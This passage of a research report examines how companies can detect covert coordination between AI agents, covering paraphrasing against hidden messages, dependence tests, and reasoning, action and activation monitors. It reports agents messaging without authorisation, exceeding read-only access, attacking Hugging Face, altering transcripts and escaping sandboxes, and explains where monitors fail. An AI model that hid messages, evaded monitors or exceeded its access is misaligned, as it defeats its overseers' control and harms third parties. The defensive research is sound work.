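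More recent work suggests that rewriting removes hidden messages better when it fits the hiding method. Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, found that slight rewording destroys messages in many existing schemes, but that messages in other schemes can survive it. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, report a kind of message that often survives a strong paraphraser, although a paraphraser designed with the hiding strategy in mind removed much of it.

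Dimgba and Williams compared rewriting every answer with rewriting only the ones their detector flagged. They used 104 answers, each in one clean version and three versions with hidden messages, and counted a message as destroyed if the receiver could no longer recover it in full. When a message was hidden in invisible characters, the program just deleted those characters.

| Version of the answer | Every answer altered | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
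|---|---|---|---|
| Message spread over nearly every word | 104 destroyed | 104 destroyed | 51 destroyed |
| Message in a few synonyms | 103 destroyed | 72 destroyed | 1 destroyed |
| Message in invisible characters | 104 destroyed | 104 destroyed | 104 destroyed |
| No message | 104 altered | 35 altered | 1 altered |

Rewriting removed the hidden message almost every time, so nearly all the failures came from messages the detector had missed. A company that rewrites only flagged texts would therefore gain little from a better paraphraser. In a smaller follow-up, a simulated sender that could switch between hiding methods got more information through, though the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the paraphrases partly at random gave no clear benefit.

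Damaging a message is also not the same as removing all its information. The information that survives is the mutual information between the bits sent, X, and the bits received, Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂(p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)))

The mutual information between the sent and received bits is zero if they are unrelated. Suppose the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, and rewriting leaves the receiver right about each bit 75% of the time. A long message would almost never arrive without errors, but each bit sent would still convey about 0.19 bits of information, so the channel would keep about a fifth of its capacity.

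Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, used this measure to test a commercial system that checks everything an agent sends. By default, the system makes only changes that Metere considers harmless, such as deleting invisible characters, and records what its other rewriting steps would have done. In this mode it eliminated five kinds of hidden text message and left four others intact, although it flagged those four in every trial. With every step switched on, it eliminated all nine. Metere works for the vendor and wrote both the hiding programs and the defences, so the perfect score mainly shows that the system stops the hiding methods its designer anticipated.

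Even supposedly harmless changes, such as deleting invisible characters, can introduce errors. Metere writes that invisible characters of this kind have no legitimate use in agents' text, but Dimgba and Williams advise testing any deletion rule on multilingual text first. Persian, for instance, uses an invisible character to separate parts of some words, so deleting it would misspell them.

### Times, orders, names and commits

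Rewriting suits documents and long ticket comments because the same facts can usually be worded in many ways. The company must rewrite the text before another agent reads it. Rewording a saved document isn't enough because the original stays in the version history. The company could intercept the agent's tool call and save only the paraphrase. It could also store the original for people and give other agents a paraphrase, as long as they can't reach the original another way.

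A meeting's description can go through the same process, but its time can't, because moving a meeting from three o'clock to four changes the facts. A company can still limit which times agents can choose. Similarly, Metere's system can't standardise the overall brightness of images without ruining them, so it rounds the brightness to one of eight levels. Brightness can then carry at most log₂ 8, or 3, bits of hidden information per image.

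An agent can hide a message in the order of a list. Ten tickets can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so their order can carry up to log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. If the order doesn't matter, a program can remove any such message by sorting the tickets by number. But if the company asked the agent to rank them by urgency, sorting them would undo the agent's work. Metere's system makes a similar distinction for images. It puts unsigned batches into a fixed order but leaves a sequence alone if an approved program has signed it, because some sequences, such as the pages of a presentation, have to stay in order.

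File identifiers are harder to change because other records link to them. If a program renamed invoice INV-2041, every ticket that cited the old name would have a broken link. Having the service assign identifiers is better, because the agent then never chooses them. Fixed templates can also remove the agent's choice of folder names, which OpenAI's agents used for messages. The agent may still choose which of several files to cite, and a rewriting program can't replace one citation with another without changing the ticket's meaning.

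The company has to normalise a commit before Git records it, because each commit's hash depends partly on the hash of the commit before it. Rewording an old commit would change its hash and the hash of every later commit. Links from tickets would then no longer match the project's history, and any digital signatures on those commits would become invalid. To avoid this, a program between the agent and the repository could take the agent's changes, run a code formatter, paraphrase the message and only then create the commit.

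A simpler option is for the repository to reject any code that isn't in the standard layout. The agent then has to fix the layout itself, which is safe because only one layout is accepted. This wouldn't work for the commit message, since the agent would still choose the words. Formatters also usually don't change variable names or comments, and a program that changed them automatically could break the code or confuse the people who maintain it.

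### Lost accuracy and lost evidence

A paraphrase can introduce errors. If a ticket about a payment that "failed twice after the update" is paraphrased to say that payments "have been failing since the update", an engineer may look for the wrong fault. Dimgba and Williams scored how well their paraphrases of clean answers kept the original meaning, with 1 meaning no change. In the follow-up test, the average score was about 0.96 and the lowest was 0.90. But the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, and the researchers note that such scores can't be used to verify facts or check that code works.

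Even a low error rate causes many mistakes when a company paraphrases thousands of comments. Suppose its agents write 10,000 innocent comments a day and one paraphrase in 200 contains a factual mistake. Rewriting every comment would introduce 50 mistakes a day. Rewriting only those flagged by a detector as sensitive as the one in the table would change about a third of the comments and introduce about 17 mistakes. The company could tell the paraphraser to leave numbers, names and error codes unchanged, which would prevent some of the worst mistakes but also preserve anything an agent had hidden in its choice of them.

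Rewriting can also destroy the evidence that an agent tried to send a message. If the company keeps only the paraphrase, it may stop one exchange and never learn that it should suspend the agent or search its earlier work. Metere's system therefore runs its main content checks before the paraphrasing steps. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* recommends audit logs that preserve the statistics a detector needs, which for the methods described here means keeping the original wording. The company should store each original where agents can't read it, along with the time it was written and the account that wrote it. It should also label the visible version as reworded by a program, or an investigator may blame the agent for the paraphraser's mistake.

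## Comparing agents' behaviour to find coordination

Rewording ticket comments doesn't remove signals that two agents might send through other choices, such as meeting times. A monitor may still detect this coordination without decoding the signals, because one agent's actions will predict the other's better than their shared task would explain.

### Measuring dependence

The usual measure is conditional mutual information:

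I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂(p(x,y|z)/(p(x|z)p(y|z)))

Conditional mutual information measures how many bits of information one agent's behaviour (X) provides about another's (Y) once Z is known. Z is everything both agents could legitimately have responded to, such as the task, the office calendar and the tendencies of the model they run on. The measure is zero if the agents act independently given Z.

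The hard part is choosing Z, the information the test controls for. If both agents avoid Friday because the calendar shows a holiday, a monitor that leaves the calendar out of Z will flag ordinary work as coordination. Including too much in Z causes the opposite error: if the agents coordinate through the wording of a ticket and Z includes that wording, the test won't show the dependence between their behaviour. Z should therefore include the facts in the ticket but not its exact text.

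### Why copies of one model agree without communicating

Suppose two copies of a model each choose one of four free meeting slots, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Without communicating, they choose the same slot with probability

0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52

A monitor that assumed the agents chose uniformly at random would expect 25 matches in 100 meetings, see about 52, and wrongly conclude that the agents were in contact.

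Mutual information avoids this mistake because it accounts for how often each agent picks each slot. It can still mislead if the agents' preferences change with the task. Suppose both copies favour the first slot for project reviews and the second for job interviews, each with probability 0.7, and the two kinds of meeting are equally common. A monitor that pools all the meetings will measure about 0.15 bits of shared information between agents that never communicate. Analysing reviews and interviews separately reduces the figure to zero. For comparison, if the second agent copied the first half the time and otherwise chose independently, the two would agree on 76% of reviews and share about 0.33 bits per meeting.

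The right baseline varies widely between models. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model take the same quiz, each with only some of the answers. The copies could post on a shared wiki, although the rules forbade sharing answers. The wiki had no search or page list, so a copy could find another's page only by guessing its exact title. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B chose the same title with probability 0.64 and two copies of Qwen3-8B with probability 0.30, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy did so with probability 0.054.

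Copies of a model can give the same answer even when they are rewarded for differing. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and a group of people on open questions, such as naming a city. When matching earned a reward, copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When differing earned the reward, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Increasing the randomness of the models' word choices lowered agreement, so a baseline measured at one setting may not apply at another. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 20 models, without communicating, often coordinated as well as people did, and that using models from one family raised agreement.

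Models from different developers also make similar errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Agents from two companies could therefore make the same odd mistake without any contact.

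Coordination is also harder to detect by comparing agents' actions when the agents have the same task. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents with the same ExploitGym task formed teams on the message board, but those agents would probably have behaved alike even without coordinating.

### Finding a fair baseline

A company can measure innocent agreement by running copies of its agents separately on the same tasks. Tan and colleagues used pairs of copies to predict what larger groups would do if each copy acted independently. Suppose a share π of the copies that have an answer post it under the title that another copy looks up. With h such copies, the chance that at least one has posted it there is

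1 − (1 − π)ʰ

If π is 0.2, the chance is 20% with one copy and about 83% with eight. Sharing can therefore grow quickly with group size even if no copy changes its behaviour.

The full prediction, which also allows for copies that post guesses, had a median error of 2 percentage points for groups of up to 16. In groups of 32 or more, four of the five models shared more than predicted. With 128 copies, Gemma copies that lacked an answer took it from another copy 93% of the time, compared with a predicted 79%. The researchers traced Gemma's extra sharing to copies that posted more after seeing how much others had posted.

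This comparison can miss coordination in smaller groups. With 16 copies, Gemma's results were close to the independent prediction, yet the agents still broke the rule 73% of the time. A monitor that compared only page titles would have detected only a shared preference. Comparing answers would have revealed the sharing, because the researchers had made the answers up at random and an agent was very unlikely to guess so many. Comparing information that only one agent received is therefore more useful than comparing choices that any copy might make.

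Small samples also tend to make estimates of mutual information too high. For two independent agents that each choose among four slots, 100 meetings would give an estimate of roughly 0.07 bits on average instead of zero. Dividing those meetings evenly among ten kinds of task leaves only ten of each, which makes the error larger. To correct for this with a permutation test, the monitor repeatedly shuffles one agent's choices among tasks of the same kind and recalculates the mutual information each time. Shuffling breaks any link between the agents but leaves their habits intact. The real value counts as evidence of coordination only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

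Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used shuffles to study agents that could not send messages. Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Across 600 groups, Riedl found strong evidence of dependence that individual agents' behaviour could not explain. Office agents that all watch the same budget total might likewise look coordinated without exchanging messages. But only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual 5% significance test on their own, no more than chance would produce. The evidence came from combining hundreds of groups, which a company with one team of agents could not do.

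### A detector for agents from different organisations

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, submitted for publication in August 2026, applies dependence tests to agents from several organisations that share a market or review system. The monitor knows how the task works, but for agents run by another organisation, it sees only messages, tool calls and timing.

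The detector mainly measures the mutual information, across repeated runs, between what an agent writes and an outcome such as which supplier wins a contract. It also runs a permutation test, which shuffles the agents' identities and measures how many standard deviations the real link between agents and outcomes lies above the shuffled average. Three other measurements cover unusual wording, timing and patterns of tool calls, and a trained classifier combines all five into one score. The monitor sets the threshold by scoring sessions known to be innocent. For a false positive rate of 1%, it picks the score that only 1% of those sessions exceed.

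The paper assumes that an innocent agent's output reveals almost nothing about the outcome, which is doubtful in its own auction example. The lowest bid normally wins an honest auction, so bids should predict the winner, and a supplier with lower costs should win more often than its rivals. Using innocent auctions to set the alert threshold would prevent many of the resulting false alerts, but with a higher threshold the monitor would also miss more collusion. Conditioning on each supplier's costs would be better, if the monitor could learn them.

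The planned experiments cover simulated auctions, grant reviews and code reviews, with 4 to 16 agents and up to half of them colluding. The simulated opponent knows how the detector works but not which innocent sessions were used to set its threshold. It revises the colluders' method for up to eight rounds to lower their score, which makes the test tougher than one with a fixed hiding method. The paper says that *Audit the Whisper* (2025), an earlier detector that also uses mutual information, adapted only within a fixed family of methods and had no agents with tools.

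The experiments have not yet produced any error rates. The paper labels every number in its results tables as an "illustrative placeholder", including an AUROC of 0.99 against a fixed method. The study therefore offers a design and an argument about limits, but no evidence yet that the detector works.

The argument about limits doesn't depend on the missing data. If α is the false positive rate, ε the relative entropy between innocent and colluding behaviour, and ρ the share of the colluders' messages that the monitor sees, then

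detection rate ≤ α + √(ρε/2)

In the formula, ε is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With ε at 0.005 and α at 1%, a detector with this access can catch at most 6% of cases, or at most 4.5% if it has access to only half the messages.

The paper suggests linking each agent's sessions under a stable identity so that the monitor can combine evidence from messages across sessions. It also warns that agents can coordinate by choosing which true statements to make, which leaves few statistical traces. It adds that instructed collusion may be easier to detect than spontaneous collusion.

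### Checking who gains

An audit can also compare the results of agents' choices. In the main experiment in *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents divided up Jira tickets and were supposed to maximise the team's total score. An agent's regret is how much better it could have done with another choice, given what everyone else chose. The audit computes a suspected group's coalition advantage, which is the other agents' average regret minus the group's. If the suspects could each have gained one more point and the others four, the advantage is 3.

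The researchers then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs of the same tasks without the channel. Across 19 models, a language model judge rated the agents' conversations 0.51 points more collusive on a scale from 0 to 5. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the study found no clear effect on what the agents did. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. For GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers selected because its initial result was high, the advantage rose by 2.18 over 50 paired runs (interval 0.07 to 4.30).

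Even the judge's result may overstate the problem. In one private message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work. Most managers would welcome that. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the study provides no way to separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

The method needs information that an office may lack. Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents might form a coalition, what each could have chosen and what each choice was worth. A company that doesn't know which agents to suspect might have to test every pair. With 200 agents there are 19,900 pairs, so a 1% false positive rate would flag about 199 innocent ones. Many kinds of office work also have no score for calculating regret.

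### Withholding or replacing the shared record

Agents' actions can be related for reasons the monitor hasn't thought of. To test whether a particular record connects them, a company can change the record and see whether the agents' behaviour changes. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this by replacing the agents' shared store with private ones, after which no runs succeeded.

In the meeting example, the company could hide the first agent's ticket comments from the second in a random half of their project reviews. If agreement falls from 76% to 52%, the comments account for all the excess. With 50 reviews in each half, a fall of that size would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. The random split is important because if staff hid the comments only in difficult cases, the difficulty itself might explain the change.

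Tan and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by adding a record. In pairs of Gemma agents, copies that received an answer after the first round posted it 20% of the time. When they had first read a real page from a 64-copy game, the rate rose to 63%, close to the 67% in the 64-copy game. The rate was 46% when the page contained only the other copies' answers and about 30% when it contained only their requests, so the effect depended on both.

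The replacement has to be realistic. When the researchers wrote imitation notes instead of using real ones, 32 notes raised posting by only 17.6 percentage points, and two of the three preregistered tests failed. A company that replaced a suspicious ticket with a crude substitute might learn more about how agents react to the substitute than about the original.

An intervention can show that a record affects an agent's behaviour, but not that the agents intended to coordinate or hid anything. The second agent may just need the description of the fault. A third group of tasks, in which it sees a paraphrase with the same facts, would help to separate these explanations. If its behaviour changes only when the comments are missing, it was probably using the facts. If its behaviour also changes with the paraphrase, the original wording may have conveyed extra information, or the paraphraser may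 have made a mistake. Seeing no change doesn't rule out coordination, since the agents may be using a different record or coordinating too rarely for the test to detect.

Exposing a private channel can counter coordination as well as test for it. Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read the private channel and report any coordination to the whole team. In 40 paired runs with agents told to favour their own group, the coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Exposure worked in this setting, but the result doesn't show which messages had helped the group.

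Withholding a record during live work can cause the mistakes the record exists to prevent, such as double bookings and repeated repairs, which staff then have to find and correct. Running the test on a copy of the workspace avoids this, but the copy must include everything the agents would normally see, and the company must pay for many runs because the agents' choices are partly random. Agents may also find another place to communicate, as OpenAI's did on the rebuilt package server, so a change in behaviour might not last long.

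### Logs spread across several companies

Suppose a supplier's agent and a customer's agent both use a ticket system that a third company runs. The supplier and the customer each know their own agent's instructions. That company's log shows what both agents did, but not their instructions. None of the three can calculate the conditional mutual information alone, and the supplier may be unwilling to reveal instructions that include its lowest acceptable price.

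Tan and colleagues recount a similar case. According to a September 2026 report, OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German public wiki in May and June, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. The edits were on the wiki, while any record of the agents' tasks and reasoning would have been at OpenAI. A monitor that checked only OpenAI's own package server would have missed the edits.

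Even within one company, the records may be incomplete. METR states that its data left out a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the Hugging Face attack. A dependence test can miss coordination when messages are missing, or wrongly flag innocent agents when task records are missing.

Intervening requires less data, because the ticket provider could withhold a record without seeing either agent's instructions. Both customers would still have to accept the disruption and agree on what counts as a change in behaviour. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* lists detection on encrypted or hashed records as future work. Such detection might let companies compare their agents without revealing what the agents wrote.

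## Monitoring reasoning, actions and internal states

A company that sees only its agents' messages, tool calls and timing has to infer contact between them from their behavior. Whoever runs the model can also read the agent's chain of thought, have a second model review each action before it happens, or measure the model's activations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what an AI system is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of the techniques are new and have limits that researchers don't understand well.

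### Reading the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another language model that reads an agent's written reasoning, often alongside its actions. It can find a plan to communicate before any message reaches a shared record. OpenAI published a line of reasoning from the agent that left the first note on the package server in May: "Could communicate by uploading note 'anyone found softtrace?' but likely no." In July another agent wrote: "We're attacking third-party HF [Hugging Face] using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor could have flagged either sentence without decoding anything.

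According to OpenAI, the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say which activity would have triggered the alert. Agents had been posting on the July board for two and a half days before the break-in, but they had also reached the internet and taken control of a machine that hosted their sandbox, so the alert might have come from one of those steps rather than from a note. OpenAI's examples of what the monitors look for include deception, data theft and sabotage, but not messages between agents, although OpenAI plans to require staff to escalate such messages.

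### What OpenAI's review of training measured

After the incident, OpenAI used its monitors to search the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past runs. It found that unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat over one training run, while serious forms of it, such as passing on data, rose sharply. OpenAI says agents rarely use improvised channels in training.

OpenAI had used its findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall (detection rate) for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. That makes sense for reconstructing what happened, but the results don't show what a monitor would have found in May, when nobody knew what to look for. A monitor improved this way may also miss forms of coordination that the investigators never came across.

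A flat rate is hard to interpret without the monitor's error rates. If r is the true share of runs with unauthorised communication, c the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate, the share of runs it flags is

cr + f(1 − r)

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the true share quadruples from 0.05% to 0.2%, the flagged share rises only from about 1.04% to 1.16%, which would look flat on most graphs. The rise in serious cases may be more reliable, since a monitor is less likely to mistake ordinary work for an agent passing on data. But OpenAI published neither rate for either category.

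AISI reported more about its monitor in a study of models that cheat on tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on examples that people had found to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, and OpenAI's rates warrant at least as much caution.

### Reviewing actions before they happen

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions. The call then goes ahead, waits for the user's confirmation or is blocked. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

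This doesn't show that the reviewer would have flagged the notes. In normal use it checks only calls that need elevated permissions. METR found that agents could post on the main July board with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, so the reviewer might never have seen those posts. OpenAI also doesn't define "dangerous actions". Stealing a credential clearly qualifies, but creating a folder with a request for help in its name might not, because it does no damage by itself.

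A high success rate against attacks is also weak evidence that a reviewer will catch quieter behaviour. Suppose a reviewer catches each forbidden action with probability 60%, independently of the others. An agent that takes five such actions escapes notice only 1% of the time (0.4⁵), but an agent that takes just one, such as posting a note, escapes 40% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate for the experiments, so a company can't tell how much ordinary work the reviewer would interrupt.

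To look for notes between agents, a reviewer would need to see the text of each proposed comment and know which agents may communicate and where. For example, "Does anyone have the April export?" is a normal ticket comment from an agent on a team, but a violation from one that is supposed to work alone.

A reviewer also needs an accurate account of the agent's action. In some of the altered transcripts that METR found, the agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. A reviewer that relies on the agent's transcript could approve a command that never ran. For calls to a calendar or ticket system, a company can compare the approved call with the provider's log, which the agent normally can't edit.

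### Probes that compare agents' activations

Activations may reveal coordination that appears in neither the reasoning nor the messages. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether the agent is colluding. They combined the scores from all agents in a group because a monitor doesn't know in advance which agents might be working together.

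One way to combine the scores is to find the group that best explains them:

Λ = max over G of p_G(X)/p₀(X)

Here X is the full set of scores, p₀(X) is how likely those scores are if nobody is colluding, and p_G(X) is how likely they are if group G is colluding. Suppose the scores of agents A, B and C are independent, and are 4, 3 and 0.5 times as likely under collusion as under honest work. The ratio p_G(X)/p₀(X) is then 12 for A and B together, 2 for A and C, 1.5 for B and C, and 6 for all three. Λ is the largest of these, 12, so A and B are the main suspects. A monitor could instead average the four ratios, which gives about 5.4.

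The maximum suits a small group with a strong signal, while the average takes account of every possible group. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so one will often look suspicious by chance, and the alert threshold has to rise to allow for this. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is always the most powerful for this problem, and none of their methods performed best on every task.

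The researchers trained the probes on simulated committee discussions in which some agents had been told to collude, then tested them on different tasks without retraining. In one task, a blackjack game, a player counted cards and used ordinary table talk to secretly tell a partner when to raise its bets. The experiments used four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in blackjack.

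In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, a monitor that read only the conversation did badly. When told to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not. When given examples from the probes' training data, it caught 11 of 20 colluding games. The text monitors could tell colluding games from honest ones only after seeing a few examples of the type of signalling used, and a company would rarely have such examples.

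The figure of 0.99 to 1.00 somewhat overstates the performance a company could expect, because it comes from whichever method did best on each model, and a company would have to choose a method before it knew the results. The probes were also less reliable on the other new scenarios, which included sabotaged code reviews.

More importantly, the colluding agents in these tests were following instructions. Rose and colleagues also tried the detectors on other researchers' simulations, where collusion emerged without instructions. In one simulation, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so reading the transcripts would have been almost useless. The detectors only partly generalised to these simulations. The probes may have learned to recognise an agent that has accepted an instruction to collude, which could differ internally from an agent that drifts into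 collusion. OpenAI's agents were closer to the second kind, and some may have treated a note as ordinary help.

Fixed alert thresholds were another weak point. Rose and colleagues cite later work by Das and others, who told colluding agents that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked most colluding cases above innocent ones, but the share they caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. This could happen if all the scores fell together, which would preserve the ranking but leave fewer cases reaching the threshold.

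### Checking the same agents every day

An office monitor would check the same agents repeatedly, which creates another source of false alerts. If a test with a 1% false positive rate is run on an innocent group on each of 250 working days, it has about a 92% chance of raising at least one false alert, assuming the days are independent.

Rose and colleagues describe a way to limit false alerts by accumulating evidence. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1, and each day it multiplies the total by how many times as likely that day's scores are under collusion as under honest work. If it raises an alert only when the total reaches 1/α, the chance that it ever raises a false alert is at most α. For a 1% limit, the total must reach 100. A group whose scores are twice as likely under collusion every day would pass that on the seventh day, when the total is 2⁷, or 128.

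The guarantee depends on knowing what scores agents get when they aren't colluding, and those scores could change whenever the company updates its model. Rose and colleagues also warn that the guarantee may not hold exactly if no one knows which group to suspect, as would usually be the case in an office.

### An auction with a private channel

*Beyond the Transcript*, the August 2026 auction study, tested a channel that no transcript would show. One bidder's internal numbers went into another's input without being turned into words. Some bidders aimed to keep prices low. The researchers prepared a fixed signal that made low bids more likely, and they told the receiving bidder to work out the signal's strategic meaning. The agents therefore didn't invent the channel or the signal.

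The monitor first checked whether a private message looked unusual compared with innocent ones. It then measured whether the message had changed the receiver's bids:

S = max(0, E_q[a] − E_p[a]) + 5D(p‖q)

Here p is the probability of each possible bid a after the suspect message, and q is the probability of that bid in a matched control, preferably one where the researchers had blocked the message. E is the average bid, and D is the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a bidder would offer 10, 15 or 20 credits with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 without the message, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 with it. The average bid falls from 16.25 to 13.75, which adds 2.5 to the score. The entropy term adds about 0.9 if measured in nats, so the total is about 3.4.

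A third check looked for internal features that rarely appeared in innocent messages. Each check counted fully only if the message had failed the one before it. When both bidders used the same kind of model, the three checks had average AUROCs of 0.758, 0.814 and 0.781 on their own. Together they reached 0.993 for these pairs and 0.854 for mixed pairs. For mixed pairs, the researchers first had to translate between the two models' internal numbers, using examples of innocent communication.

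The controls are the study's main strength. In one, bidders had the goal of keeping prices low but never received the private signal, so the researchers could separate the signal's effect from the goal's. Other controls used innocent signals, put the collusion in public text, or didn't give bidders the goal of keeping prices low. The two headline figures include collusion in public text as well as in the private channel, so they don't measure how well the monitor detects hidden signals alone.

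The monitor also depended on these controls. It had access to a matched version of the decision without the signal, and this comparison alone scored a perfect 1.000 in auctions with up to 100 bidders. The other two checks scored between 0.5 and 0.667 in those auctions, little or no better than guessing. Some of these results come from as few as two groups of test cases, and all the bidders in the larger auctions used the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

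This set-up is very different from an office, where tickets and calendars carry words and times rather than activations, so this channel exists only if someone has connected the models to each other. The researchers also knew which bidders would exchange signals, so they had to inspect at most 20 exchanges in the largest auctions, although 100 bidders can form 9,900 sender-receiver pairs.

The comparison could work with text. An agent's operator could remove one ticket comment from the agent's input, rerun the model and compare the probabilities of the next tool call with and without the comment. This would take less work than withholding the comment from a live workspace, but it has the same limit: a change in the probabilities may only mean that the agent needed the facts in the comment.

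### Monitoring newer models

These monitors may become less reliable as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

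One of those properties is that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes AISI's test of how far models can get without doing so. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Deciding to leave a note for another agent is presumably much easier than solving such problems, so if an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention the idea, that is weak evidence that the agent never considered it.

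AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

Training could make the problem worse. Rose and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 as evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile under optimisation pressure. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to stop writing about a behaviour without giving it up. OpenAI plans to use more reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training, but does not specify in its description whether they will score the chain of thought.

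In another of AISI's tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with safeguards switched off.

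Escaping from a sandbox differs from leaving a note for another agent, so the 45% can't serve as an estimate for covert coordination. But if complex escapes are easier to catch than simple ones, action monitors may miss coordination in an office, where one agent can pass information to another with a single edit.

Activation monitors don't depend on what a model writes, so they are attractive as written reasoning becomes less informative. Rose and colleagues cite 2024 work by Anthropic in which simple probes reliably detected "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. But as with the instructed collusion, the researchers had set up the bad behaviour themselves, so the result may not carry over to behaviour that emerges without instructions.

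### Who can see what

Which of these monitors a defender can use depends mostly on who runs the model.

| Who is monitoring | Actions | Written reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company running an open-weight model itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company renting a model | Yes, for its own agents | Often only a summary | No |
| SaaS provider | Only those in its own service | No | No |

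The blackjack results are therefore most useful to the first two groups. Oxford Engineering says the probes are relatively simple to run and need relatively little compute, but they require access to every monitored agent's activations.

A company that rents its agents can still put a reviewer between them and their tools, since it controls the accounts they use. A summary of the agents' reasoning is less dependable than this reviewer. The May agent's idea of communicating took up one short sentence, which a summary focused on the missing file could easily have left out. The company could ask the developer to monitor the full reasoning and share only the alerts. It would need to tell the developer which agents are allowed to communicate, and it should ask for the monitor's false positive rate and recall on work like its own.

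A SaaS provider can see when several customers' agents use the same record, but it cannot see the agents' instructions. It can therefore help most by logging reads as well as writes and recording which agent made each one.

The auction monitor used internal states from both the sender and the receiver, so partial access would limit it more than it may seem. If a platform could inspect a random half of its agents, it would have both sides of only about a quarter of the pairs.

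*Beyond the Transcript* also measured how partial access affects attempts to stop the collusion. Where the researchers had internal access to a colluding bidder, they replaced its signals or decisions with innocent versions. For the rest, they relied on instructions to act independently. The receivers' bids moved 12% of the way back to normal with instructions alone, 35% with internal access to a quarter of the colluding bidders, 70% with access to half and 93% with access to three quarters. A real platform should expect to do worse, because the researchers already knew which bidders were colluding and the innocent versions came from the same reruns that defined normal bidding.
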